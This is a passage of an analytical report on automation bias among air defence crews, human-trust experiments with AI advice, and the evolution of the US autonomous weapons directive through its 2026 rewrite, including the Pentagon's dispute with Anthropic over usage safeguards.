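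Errors would also be hard to trace, because a one-way drone destroys its own computer when it strikes, whereas the Vincennes survived with its recordings. Bondar and Mande write that Russia learns from every engagement, but learning from a drone that has lost its link requires another drone watching or a signal that gets through. Otherwise, the side that launched the drone may not know what it hit.

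## Experiments on how operators trust automated advice

Accident investigators see only the cases that ended badly, so they cannot measure how often operators accept a computer's mistakes. Experimenters can, because they know the right answer in every trial and can make the computer err on purpose. People in these experiments sometimes follow wrong advice. They also reject good advice, which can be just as dangerous during an attack.

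### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer had far lower response rates than those who relied on the instruments.

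Psychologists divide the mistakes people make when relying on automated advice into two kinds. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. An error of commission is following the machine's advice when that advice is wrong. A Patriot crew makes an error of omission if it assumes the sky is empty because nothing appears on the screen, and an error of commission if it fires at an aircraft because the screen shows a missile.

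Unlike a wrong recommendation, a missing alarm gives the operator no cue to check. Alberdi et al. (2009) studied omission errors among health care workers who used computer alerts. They objected to the word "over-reliance" because they thought it led organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. For example, if a computer has nearly always raised the alarm when it should, its operator has good reason to take the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong, and more training would not change that.

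Professionals make these errors too. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. This is also a problem for investigators who rely on a crew's memory, as they did after the Vincennes shootdown.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied automation bias in military decisions made under time pressure. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she writes that full automation is often best for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail, but she is more cautious about decisions in changing surroundings with many outside influences. Shooting at mortar rounds is close to a rigid task, while Patriot's work among friendly aircraft in 2003 was not.

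### Recent experiments with soldiers and officers

The results of the newest military experiments are less alarming. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

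This design can show whether people trust a machine more than a person, but not whether they trust both too much. The air defence officer on the Vincennes accepted his sailors' reports without checking them, and would have shown no automation bias in such a comparison.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with a task closer to air defence. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the picture hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice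 was right.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey. The table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. The last row is a rough estimate rather than a figure from the paper.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
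| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer | About 50% | About 80% |

The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to distrust. The data support the first conclusion. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

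The finding on distrust is doubtful. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and 44 percent of all their rounds came with AI advice. At that rate, about 519 of the easier rounds had advice, which is close to the 516 in the table. The table's count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

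The estimate in the last row corrects for this. If half the advice was correct, the cadets received about 258 correct recommendations. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, only about 59 of those recommendations contradicted them. They changed their answers 29 times (258 − 229), so they rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent for the public. The cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice, which would raise their rejection rate and bring it closer to the public's.

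Other recent studies tested less demanding situations or asked only for opinions. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on screen. In simple scenes, where people felt sure of what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. Patriot operators see a symbol instead of a scene, so they cannot rely on their own view of the target in this way.

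Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control over it and it was subject to international rules. Lushenko thinks this contradicts claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. But he told the officers how precise each system was, which a crew in combat may not know. Hawley made a similar point about the Army's questionnaires, in which soldiers new to a system "don't know what they don't know".

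Workload is harder to study. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 people used a decision tree to classify threats in a simulated combat control system. The researchers measured how error rates changed as the number of tasks grew, and discarded data from the ten people who completed less than 55 percent of the tasks. That makes sense for estimating error rates, but a crew in a saturation attack may resemble those ten people.

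### Who takes the machine's advice

The 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an early version of a paper published in 2024, found that people changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they changed it after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI:

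| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as hearing about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI tools | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People with no background in AI were wary of it, those with some background relied on it most, and those with the most background were more selective. The differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing should take advice from a source that seems better informed.

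Skilled participants were less influenced by advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores did so 18 percent of the time. This matters for Patriot because crews that leave identification to the computer lose practice at it, and may then have good reason to doubt their own judgement.

### When distrust costs more

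An operator who rejects a correct warning may let a missile through, so a check at the console can do harm as well as good. Suppose that a system labels a share *a* of tracks correctly, and that its crew catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly rejects a share *r* of its correct labels. The share of tracks that end up wrong is:

(1 − a) × (1 − c) + a × r

The table uses invented figures for a crew that catches 60 percent of the errors and rejects 2 percent of the correct labels.

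| Labels the system gets right | Errors per 1,000 tracks if the crew accepts everything | Errors per 1,000 tracks if the crew checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 58 |
| 95% | 50 | 39 |
| 99% | 10 | 24 |

With these figures, the same crew improves a mediocre system but makes an excellent one worse, and the break-even point is about 97 percent. As software improves, a crew therefore needs better judgement to justify overruling it but gets less practice at spotting errors.

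The formula gives equal weight to all errors, but commanders should not. Over an air base full of friendly aircraft, it may be worth missing a few more drones to avoid shooting down a pilot. During a ballistic missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, it may be worth accepting more mistaken launches to miss fewer missiles. Hawley's warning against holding the computer back in a saturation attack applies to this second case.

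### What the Army Research Laboratory found among Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Vane asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory experiments usually leave out the long wait. Their participants know that another aircraft will appear within seconds, while a Patriot crew may wait for days and then have less than a minute to respond.

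Hawley, who had long warned that people monitor such screens badly, describes the watch as hard and stressful even when almost nothing happens. He compares crews' loss of skill to that of pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls and become worse at flying by hand. Simulators help, but he thinks they prepare people least well for extreme situations, the ones that need a skilled person.

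The drills criticised by the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns made this worse. Hawley uses "experiosclerosis", a word borrowed from two other researchers, to describe crews that believe they are ready for combat because they are good at routines.

Hawley wanted trainers to use "tough cases" that force crews to question the system, so they learn when to rely on it and when to look more closely. In 2007 his team reported a trial of new training methods for air defence units, which he called a tentative first step.

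His evidence comes from interviews, documents, observation and operational tests, without a comparison group. It explains how the Patriot errors came about better than it measures how often a differently trained crew would make them. But it does show that the Army assumed operators would compensate for Patriot's known classification errors and never tested whether they could.

### Which remedies work

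More education looks promising, but its effect is unproven. The West Point cadets, who had years of military instruction and some teaching about AI, made fewer than half as many errors of commission as the public. But the academy selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, in exchange for a few bonus points. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, and neither AI background nor practice scores predicted the errors within the combined sample. Whatever made the cadets less prone to these errors, a course on how AI works may not be enough to reproduce it.

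Displaying the machine's confidence helps only if the confidence is justified. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when Kahn and colleagues said the source had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they said it was still being tested. The researchers had chosen the advice at random, so the source described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The description therefore made cadets more likely to follow both good and bad advice, though the researchers regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Among the general public, the same description raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

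An air defence display that showed the system's overall reliability would have the same problem. The Patriot software of 2003 was right about nearly all friendly flights, and a high score beside the missile symbol would have made the crews even surer that the symbol was correct. An operator needs to know how reliable each label is, for example whether it is based only on a missing IFF reply.

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed explanations removed the preference for human advice and, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Whether this improves decisions depends on whether the advice is right, because an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust,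 especially among people who know little about AI.

The same review favoured designs that prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. The aircraft experiments had such a check, since participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. On a Patriot console, the operator sees the computer's label first and has to find reasons to overrule it. Neither experiment compared the two orders, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but the cadets' low error rate may be partly due to answering first. An extra step is a much weaker check if it gives the operator no new evidence. Putting Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 added a human action before each shot, but the crew still did not look at the track data.

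In the 1998 experiment, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on the pilots, but those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may not have made them more careful, since conscientious pilots may have more of both traits. Still, the results suggest that threatening to punish crews after an accident would do little to prevent the next one. Even conscientious operators need time and a second source to double-check, so a time limit may prevent them from doing so.

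### From the laboratory to a crew under attack

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable subjects because there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. The West Point results contradict this, since cadets scored much higher in practice and followed wrong advice less often. The cadets are a good match for Patriot crews in age. They averaged just under 23, and the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado in 2003 was 22. But the experiment did not include enlisted soldiers, who also work at the consoles, or experienced officers.

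The experiments used realistic time limits of 7 and 10 seconds, but no lives depended on the answers. Fear might make a crew stick to the computer's answer or, as on the Vincennes, to its own first guess, and these experiments cannot show which.

The reliability of the advice is a bigger difference. In the West Point experiment it was wrong about half the time, so cadets had many chances to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. A deployed air defence system is consistently accurate, so a crew that has watched it get hundreds of tracks right would probably have a higher error rate than the cadets' 8.3 percent.

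Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's procedures can require soldiers to trust a system more than they should, and that no test of individual judgement would detect this. They apply the point to Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed human targets in Gaza. Early reports said that operators approved its suggestions within seconds, but the researchers think these reports were probably wrong and that commanders had decided in advance how much confidence was enough. The Army's training of Patriot crews before 2003 similarly led them to trust the system too much.

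In the West Point experiment, every participant knew that there was an aircraft to identify and answered before any advice arrived. The experiment therefore could not measure errors of omission, such as a crew missing an attack that its computer had failed to detect.

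## The US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The main exception is air defences that work under an operator's supervision, so Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx are largely exempt from this approval.

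The Pentagon replaced the directive with a longer version in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though an unpublished one may exist.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can pick targets and fire at them without further human action. The definition includes weapons that their operators can stop. Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are therefore autonomous weapons under US policy, although public debate mostly uses the term for drones that find and attack targets on their own.

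A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 edition of the directive did not define that phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group, but not a type of target, such as one model of aircraft. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Scharre (2023) considers this the new edition's most significant clarification. An operator who lets Patriot fire at whatever it classifies as a ballistic missile, rather than approving fire at one track, has chosen only a type of target.

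Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon still has not explained how narrowly an operator must define a group. It overlooks the sentence that rules out whole types of target, but it raises a harder case, in which a commander sends drones against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. Air defence crews could face the same problem if they approve fire on a group of drones that then splits up among friendly aircraft.

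### The two editions compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Same |
| Strength of assurance | Testing and training must "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | They must provide "sufficient confidence" |
| Time and area | Weapon must finish an engagement in the time its commander and operator intend | Adds geographic area and other limits |
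| Testing after changes | Services retest after any change | Services retest, and also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings |
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding | Same, and again if an approved weapon changes substantially |
| Waiver for urgent need | Does not extend to the legal review | No such exception |
| Classes exempt from senior review | Three | Four |

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that neither edition explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. That is a fair answer for air defence, since a soldier on a base in Iraq had time to approve a shot at a mortar round, but a sailor facing a supersonic missile two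 miles away would not.

A larger weakness is that the clause on judgment applies to a weapon's design. A Patriot that offers a semi-automatic mode and a way to abort a missile gives its crew room for judgment, even if the crew never uses either. Other clauses in both editions require the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and require commanders to use the weapons with care. Patriot crews gained little from these clauses at first. The Pentagon's test office found their training still inadequate in a test that ended in November 2017, five years after the first edition.

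The limits on time also restrict air defence less than they seem to, because they govern how long an engagement lasts, not how long a crew leaves automatic mode on. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for 100 hours when it missed the Scud, but any engagement would have taken only a minute or two. The limits are an important restriction on a drone that searches for lorries, and Scharre concludes that the 2023 wording bars the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

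The new duty to monitor a weapon's surroundings comes closer to addressing what went wrong with Patriot. The system's software was designed for a Soviet raid, but by 2003 it was working among 41,000 friendly flights. Under the 2023 edition, the Army would have to consider whether that change called for new tests. This helps only if someone acts on the conclusion, and the test office's requests for Patriot exercises with allied aircraft were still unmet in 2017.

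Human Rights Watch counts six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the directive and regards the phrase as weaker than "ensure", and Scharre agrees. The 2023 edition also defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing. This is at least candid, since a commander who tolerates no mistaken launches will let missiles through. But the edition gives no figure for what is acceptable.

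Both editions of the directive define an unintended engagement to include unacceptable collateral damage, in a passage that Human Rights Watch does not quote. Human Rights Watch is therefore less convincing when it worries that the new definition covers only attacks on the wrong target. A missile fired at a friendly jet is an unintended engagement under either definition.

### How air defences became the exception

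The 2012 edition exempted three classes from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

The wording of the supervised class closely fits existing air defences, although neither edition names the weapons the drafters had in mind. Patriot and the land version of Phalanx defend installations, while Aegis and the ship version of Phalanx defend the vessels that carry them. The class is exempted because an attack may be too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot, which is the reason the Army and Navy had long given for automatic mode. All four systems were in service by 2012, and Scharre uses Aegis and Patriot as his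 examples of weapons with autonomous modes. The drafters most likely described what the services were already doing and let it continue.

The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's requirements on design, testing, training and legal review, and must pass the Pentagon's ordinary approvals for new equipment. But no other step exactly duplicates one of the senior reviewers' tasks. Under the 2023 edition, they must verify before development begins that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. For an air defence weapon, the most important non-targets are friendly and civil aircraft. Patriot, a weapon of the kind the exemption covers, had already killed three allied airmen when the Pentagon wrote the exemption.

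Set against the six dimensions of the autonomy envelope, the conditions for the exemption leave a good deal open.

| Dimension | What the exemption requires |
|---|---|
| Type of target | Equipment rather than people, but a crewed aircraft counts as equipment |
| Surroundings | The weapon defends an installation or vehicle; no limit on friendly or civil traffic nearby |
| Duration of use | The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack; no limit on how long automatic mode stays on |
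| Shots per human decision | No limit |
| Operator's task | An operator supervises and can stop an engagement |
| Engagement authority | No rule |

The condition on supervision requires designers to give operators the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When Patriot fired at Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003, an officer could in theory have destroyed the missiles in flight, which would satisfy a rule about design. It is unclear whether any crew could have recognised the mistake within seconds, and the directive leaves that problem to training.

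### What the 2023 list added

The 2023 edition widened the exemption in two ways. One was to cover "networked defense", so the weapon no longer has to be at the place it defends. Scharre explains that under the old wording, people on site could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. With networked defence, the operator may be supervising from elsewhere through a data link. This suits systems like IBCS, which connects distant radars and launchers, but if the link fails, the operator can lose the ability to stop the weapon. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

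The other addition is a fourth class, for supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Before 2023, the Navy would have needed senior approval to let a system like Aegis fire automatically from an uncrewed ship. It no longer does, as long as an operator supervises and the targets are equipment.

Scharre noticed that this class lacks the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Some automatic defence makes sense for an uncrewed ship because nobody is aboard to approve a shot. But the stakes make it hard to justify omitting the condition. When a missile threatens a crewed destroyer, the Navy can reasonably accept some risk to friendly aircraft to save hundreds of sailors. An attack on an uncrewed ship puts only equipment at risk, so the case for firing early on doubtful evidence is weaker, yet the rule for defending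 it is looser.

In 2023 the Pentagon also dropped an explicit design rule from the list. The 2012 directive had required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost their radio link. The corresponding 2023 clause exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as" an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link would therefore need senior review, so much of the old protection survives.

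### Would the directive have caught the widening of Patriot?

Scharre calls the new rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. If a service substantially changes the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures of an autonomous weapon the Pentagon has approved, the weapon must go through senior review again. Patriot went through changes much like these. It was given new software and new targets from 1988, and was later sent to crises abroad, where most of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

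None of those changes would have triggered a review. The rule applies to weapons that have already been through senior review, and exempt weapons have not. A separate rule covers modified weapons that were never reviewed, but not those that still fit an exempt class. Patriot would have stayed in its class because it was still defending installations against fast attacks under supervision. The land Phalanx would also have kept its exemption when the Army switched its targets from mortar rounds to drones.

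In both editions, the one limit on commanders in the field is that they need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exempt class. That would stop a commander from using Patriot's automatic mode to ambush aircraft far from anything the battery defends. The directive would not stop a commander from leaving the mode on all day, loosening the firing rules for unknown tracks or passing engagement authority down to a lieutenant.

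The Patriot batteries guarding ground forces in the Karbala Gap are a doubtful case, because troops on the move are not an installation. A lawyer who read the text strictly might have asked for approval. The directive contains no further guidance, and the Army would probably have argued that a battery also defends its own position.

### Has the senior review stopped anything?

The review may never have blocked a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Since then the department has declined to give information about particular weapons. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft identification experiments, was by 2023 running the Pentagon office that receives requests for review. He gave no more information than the spokesperson who answered DefenseScoop (2023).

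The review may have affected weapon design even though it has gone unused, because developers who want to avoid it may build weapons that require an operator to approve each target. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leave the decision to attack to a person. It is equally possible that the review has gone unused because the exempt classes and the definition of semi-autonomous cover nearly everything the services wanted. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

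Supporters of the 2023 edition valued it mainly as a guide through the bureaucracy. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to advise the services on whether a weapon needs review, which the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found helpful. The Pentagon must now also require programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, once before development and once before fielding. That could make it harder for a weapon to avoid review unnoticed, though the department does not have to publish the documents.

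Human Rights Watch wants the United States to ban weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, and objects that a waiver can remove even the senior review. But it concedes that an exemption for defence against fast or massed attacks "may be legitimate". So supporters and critics have argued mostly about weapons that do not yet exist in large numbers. The exempt air defences, which have a long record of both successes and fratricide, have received much less attention.

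The waiver became easier to request. The 2012 directive listed three officials, joined by "and", who could apply to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In 2023 the Pentagon changed "and" to "or", and Scharre infers that any one of them can now apply alone. The Pentagon also removed the exception that had kept the legal review from being waived, but another clause still requires the services to arrange legal reviews.

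### The order to rewrite it, June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set the deadline for the new directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande describe this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Pentagon rules already required an update or cancellation within ten years, so the order in effect shortens the cycle from ten years to one. Annual reviews would give the Pentagon regular chances both to learn from accidents and to relax the rules.

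The memorandum contains no instructions on the exempt classes. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for a directive consistent with a general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so officials could cite it to support either a looser or a stricter directive.

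The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. This definition does not require a person to approve a shot beforehand, so an operator on the loop fully meets it. If the new directive replaced the old phrase with controllability, supervised automatic fire would become the normal standard for all weapons instead of an exception for defensive ones. The memorandum does not order this change, and the Pentagon could keep both terms.

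In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the White House of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Just Security is less critical, arguing that the directive needs clearer definitions but no wholesale overhaul, and that the order is an opportunity to provide them. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would be useful for air defence, because the errors over Iraq and the Red Sea began with wrong labels and lost messages, well before anyone fired.

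Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. In the letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), he warned that a hasty update that weakened testing could lead to friendly fire against American and allied forces. He added that allies might respond to an accident by restricting American use of their bases and airspace, a political risk that the accident inquiries rarely discussed. He wrote that an adversary might therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. He asked six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

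The history of Patriot and Aegis supports his concern about testing, since both systems reached crews with faults that developers or testers already knew about. It gives less support to the idea that the 2023 directive was a strong safeguard. The directive required interfaces to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", and it was in force when USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024. The cruiser's crew did not know that the ship's IFF was dropping friendly replies.

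### The dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Claude was already in military use. According to ARI, news reports described its use in the war with Iran through Maven Smart System, a Pentagon targeting and intelligence platform.

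The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) summarises its offer to AI companies as closer collaboration if they comply with the Pentagon's demands. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

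There is a good argument for part of this, since a supplier that disapproves of a war should not be able to withdraw software from a crew under missile attack. But a ban on switching a system off in combat is separate from a demand that the supplier accept every lawful use in advance. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the directive is departmental policy. The Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress, and a deputy secretary can waive its senior review. A company that dropped its own restriction because of the directive would be relying on a text that the President had just ordered the Pentagon to change.

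The dispute centres on the term "fully autonomous" weapons, which the directive does not define. The term could be read broadly to include Patriot in automatic mode, which the Pentagon has used for decades and considers routine, or narrowly to cover only weapons that nobody supervises. A contract clause using the term could therefore forbid or permit the same battery, depending on who was reading it. Just Security cites the dispute as evidence that companies, officials and the public need shared definitions.

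### Recording delay as a risk

Two orders issued in the autumn may affect air defence crews sooner than the new directive. One is a memorandum of 28 September on defending American bases and infrastructure against drones, described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). It requires officials who review counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks. It also seeks to speed up safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals, and calls for a single process that would approve tested systems for military networks in days or weeks instead of months.

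A corrected version issued on 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The correction mostly changed the role of lawyers. It removed a reference to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding, and it routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

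Neither report mentions Directive 3000.09. The memoranda do not change what a weapon may do by itself, but they speed up the ordinary safety, legal and technical reviews. These reviews are the main checks left before soldiers use a supervised gun to defend a base against a drone raid, because such a gun is exempt from senior review.

Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and the officers who defended bases in Iraq and Syria found that a safety setting nobody had explained was blowing up interceptors before they reached their targets. Recording the risk created by refusing a request would help commanders find restrictions like that. But approving a request creates no record of risk unless something goes wrong, so reviewers who want a clean record have a reason to approve, even when they have found a danger to aircraft that needs another week of testing. A form that also recorded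 the risk of firing on a friendly aircraft would remove much of that bias.

The omission is more serious because many of these weapons would defend bases inside the United States, where airliners and private aircraft share the sky. A mistake there could resemble the Vincennes accident more than anything that happened in Iraq. Vincent links to another report on a new agreement in which federal agencies promised to counter drones without compromising civilian safety. How the two commitments will be weighed at a particular base depends on the reviewers whose delays are now treated as risks.

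The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed at the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memorandum issued two months later sets deadlines for establishing it. The command could collect evidence on errors across all the services, which no public source now does.

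### Congress and Geneva

Congress could set limits that the Pentagon cannot change on its own. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but they have no legal force until both chambers pass them and the President signs them or Congress overrides his veto. On 26 October, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering at least some safeguards.

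Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2013, and the United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Experts were still discussing draft text in 2025, and Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the talks had missed their core goals, partly because governments disagreed about how to define the weapons. By 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, but the United States opposed negotiating one and argued for voluntary commitments. Supervised air defences are unlikely to face a ban, because even Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for them may be legitimate. But the group also wants every autonomous weapon that remains legal to stay under meaningful human control. If a treaty defined that as Bode and Watts do, a crew would have to understand its weapon and be able to question it as well as stop it.

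## Explanations of why the limits widen

Bode and Watts think armed forces gradually gave up crews' ability to question their weapons without deciding to, and they want a treaty to guarantee that ability. Other writers blame the speed of attacks, misplaced trust or the complexity of the weapons, while officials usually describe wider automatic fire as a deliberate choice. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about when limits will move.

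| Explanation | Limits should widen when | Limits should hold or narrow when |
|---|---|---|
| Attack speed and numbers | Attacks become faster or larger | Targets are slow or few |
| Practice sets the norm | Each small step resembles the last one | Someone exposes the practice and objects |
| Trust in a quiet record | A system has gone years without a visible failure | A failure has just happened |
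| Normal accidents | Engineers add functions and links whose effects nobody can foresee | Designers simplify the system or give crews more time |
| Deliberate choice | Officials have weighed the risks and approved the change | Officials find that the risks outweigh the benefit |

### Attacks that leave no time to check

The simplest explanation is the speed of modern attacks. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who directed the US Missile Defense Agency, said this speed left "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence" (quoted by Bode and Watts). The catalogue by Watts and Bode seems to support him. In automatic mode, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun takes five to six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, and the French Crotale missile system takes six.

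Those figures measure how fast the machine can fire. The time a crew has depends on how far away its radar first sees the target. The detection distance (D) that a human check requires is:

D = R + v × (m + n × h)

Here R is the distance at which the weapon must open fire, v is the missile's speed, m is the machine's response time, n is the number of missiles arriving together and h is the time a person needs to check each one. The table is based on assumed values of 2 kilometres for R, six seconds for m and ten seconds for h.

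| Missile speed | No human check | One missile checked | Five missiles checked in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 3.8 km | 6.8 km | 18.8 km |
| 700 metres per second | 6.2 km | 13.2 km | 41.2 km |

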